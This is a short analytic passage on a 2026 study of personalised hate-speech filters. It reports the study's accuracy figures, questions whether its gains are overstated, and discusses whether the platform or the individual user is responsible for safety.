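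Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, go further and let each person define harm. They built profiles of 100 people, from very strict to very lenient, who had rated hateful comments. Each profile has separate thresholds for qualities such as insult, violence and dehumanisation, so profiles can differ in both what offends a person and how easily. They treated each person's own ratings as correct. A universal filter reached an average F1 of 61.8%, compared with 74.5% for a single model that used the profiles and 81.5% for a system of several cooperating models.

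These gains may be overstated. The test used 1,702 ratings, or about 17 per person, and each person had rated only 10 to 25 comments, so it probably reused ratings that had helped build the profiles. The best system also hid about a third of the comments people considered acceptable, although it missed only two of the 752 they considered hateful.

Gajewska and colleagues warn that personal filters can shift the work of staying safe from the platform to the targets of abuse. They propose that the platform remain responsible for a baseline of safety, with personal settings applied on top. A personal filter affects what one reader sees, but a platform that removes a post for everyone still has to choose whose definition of harm to apply.
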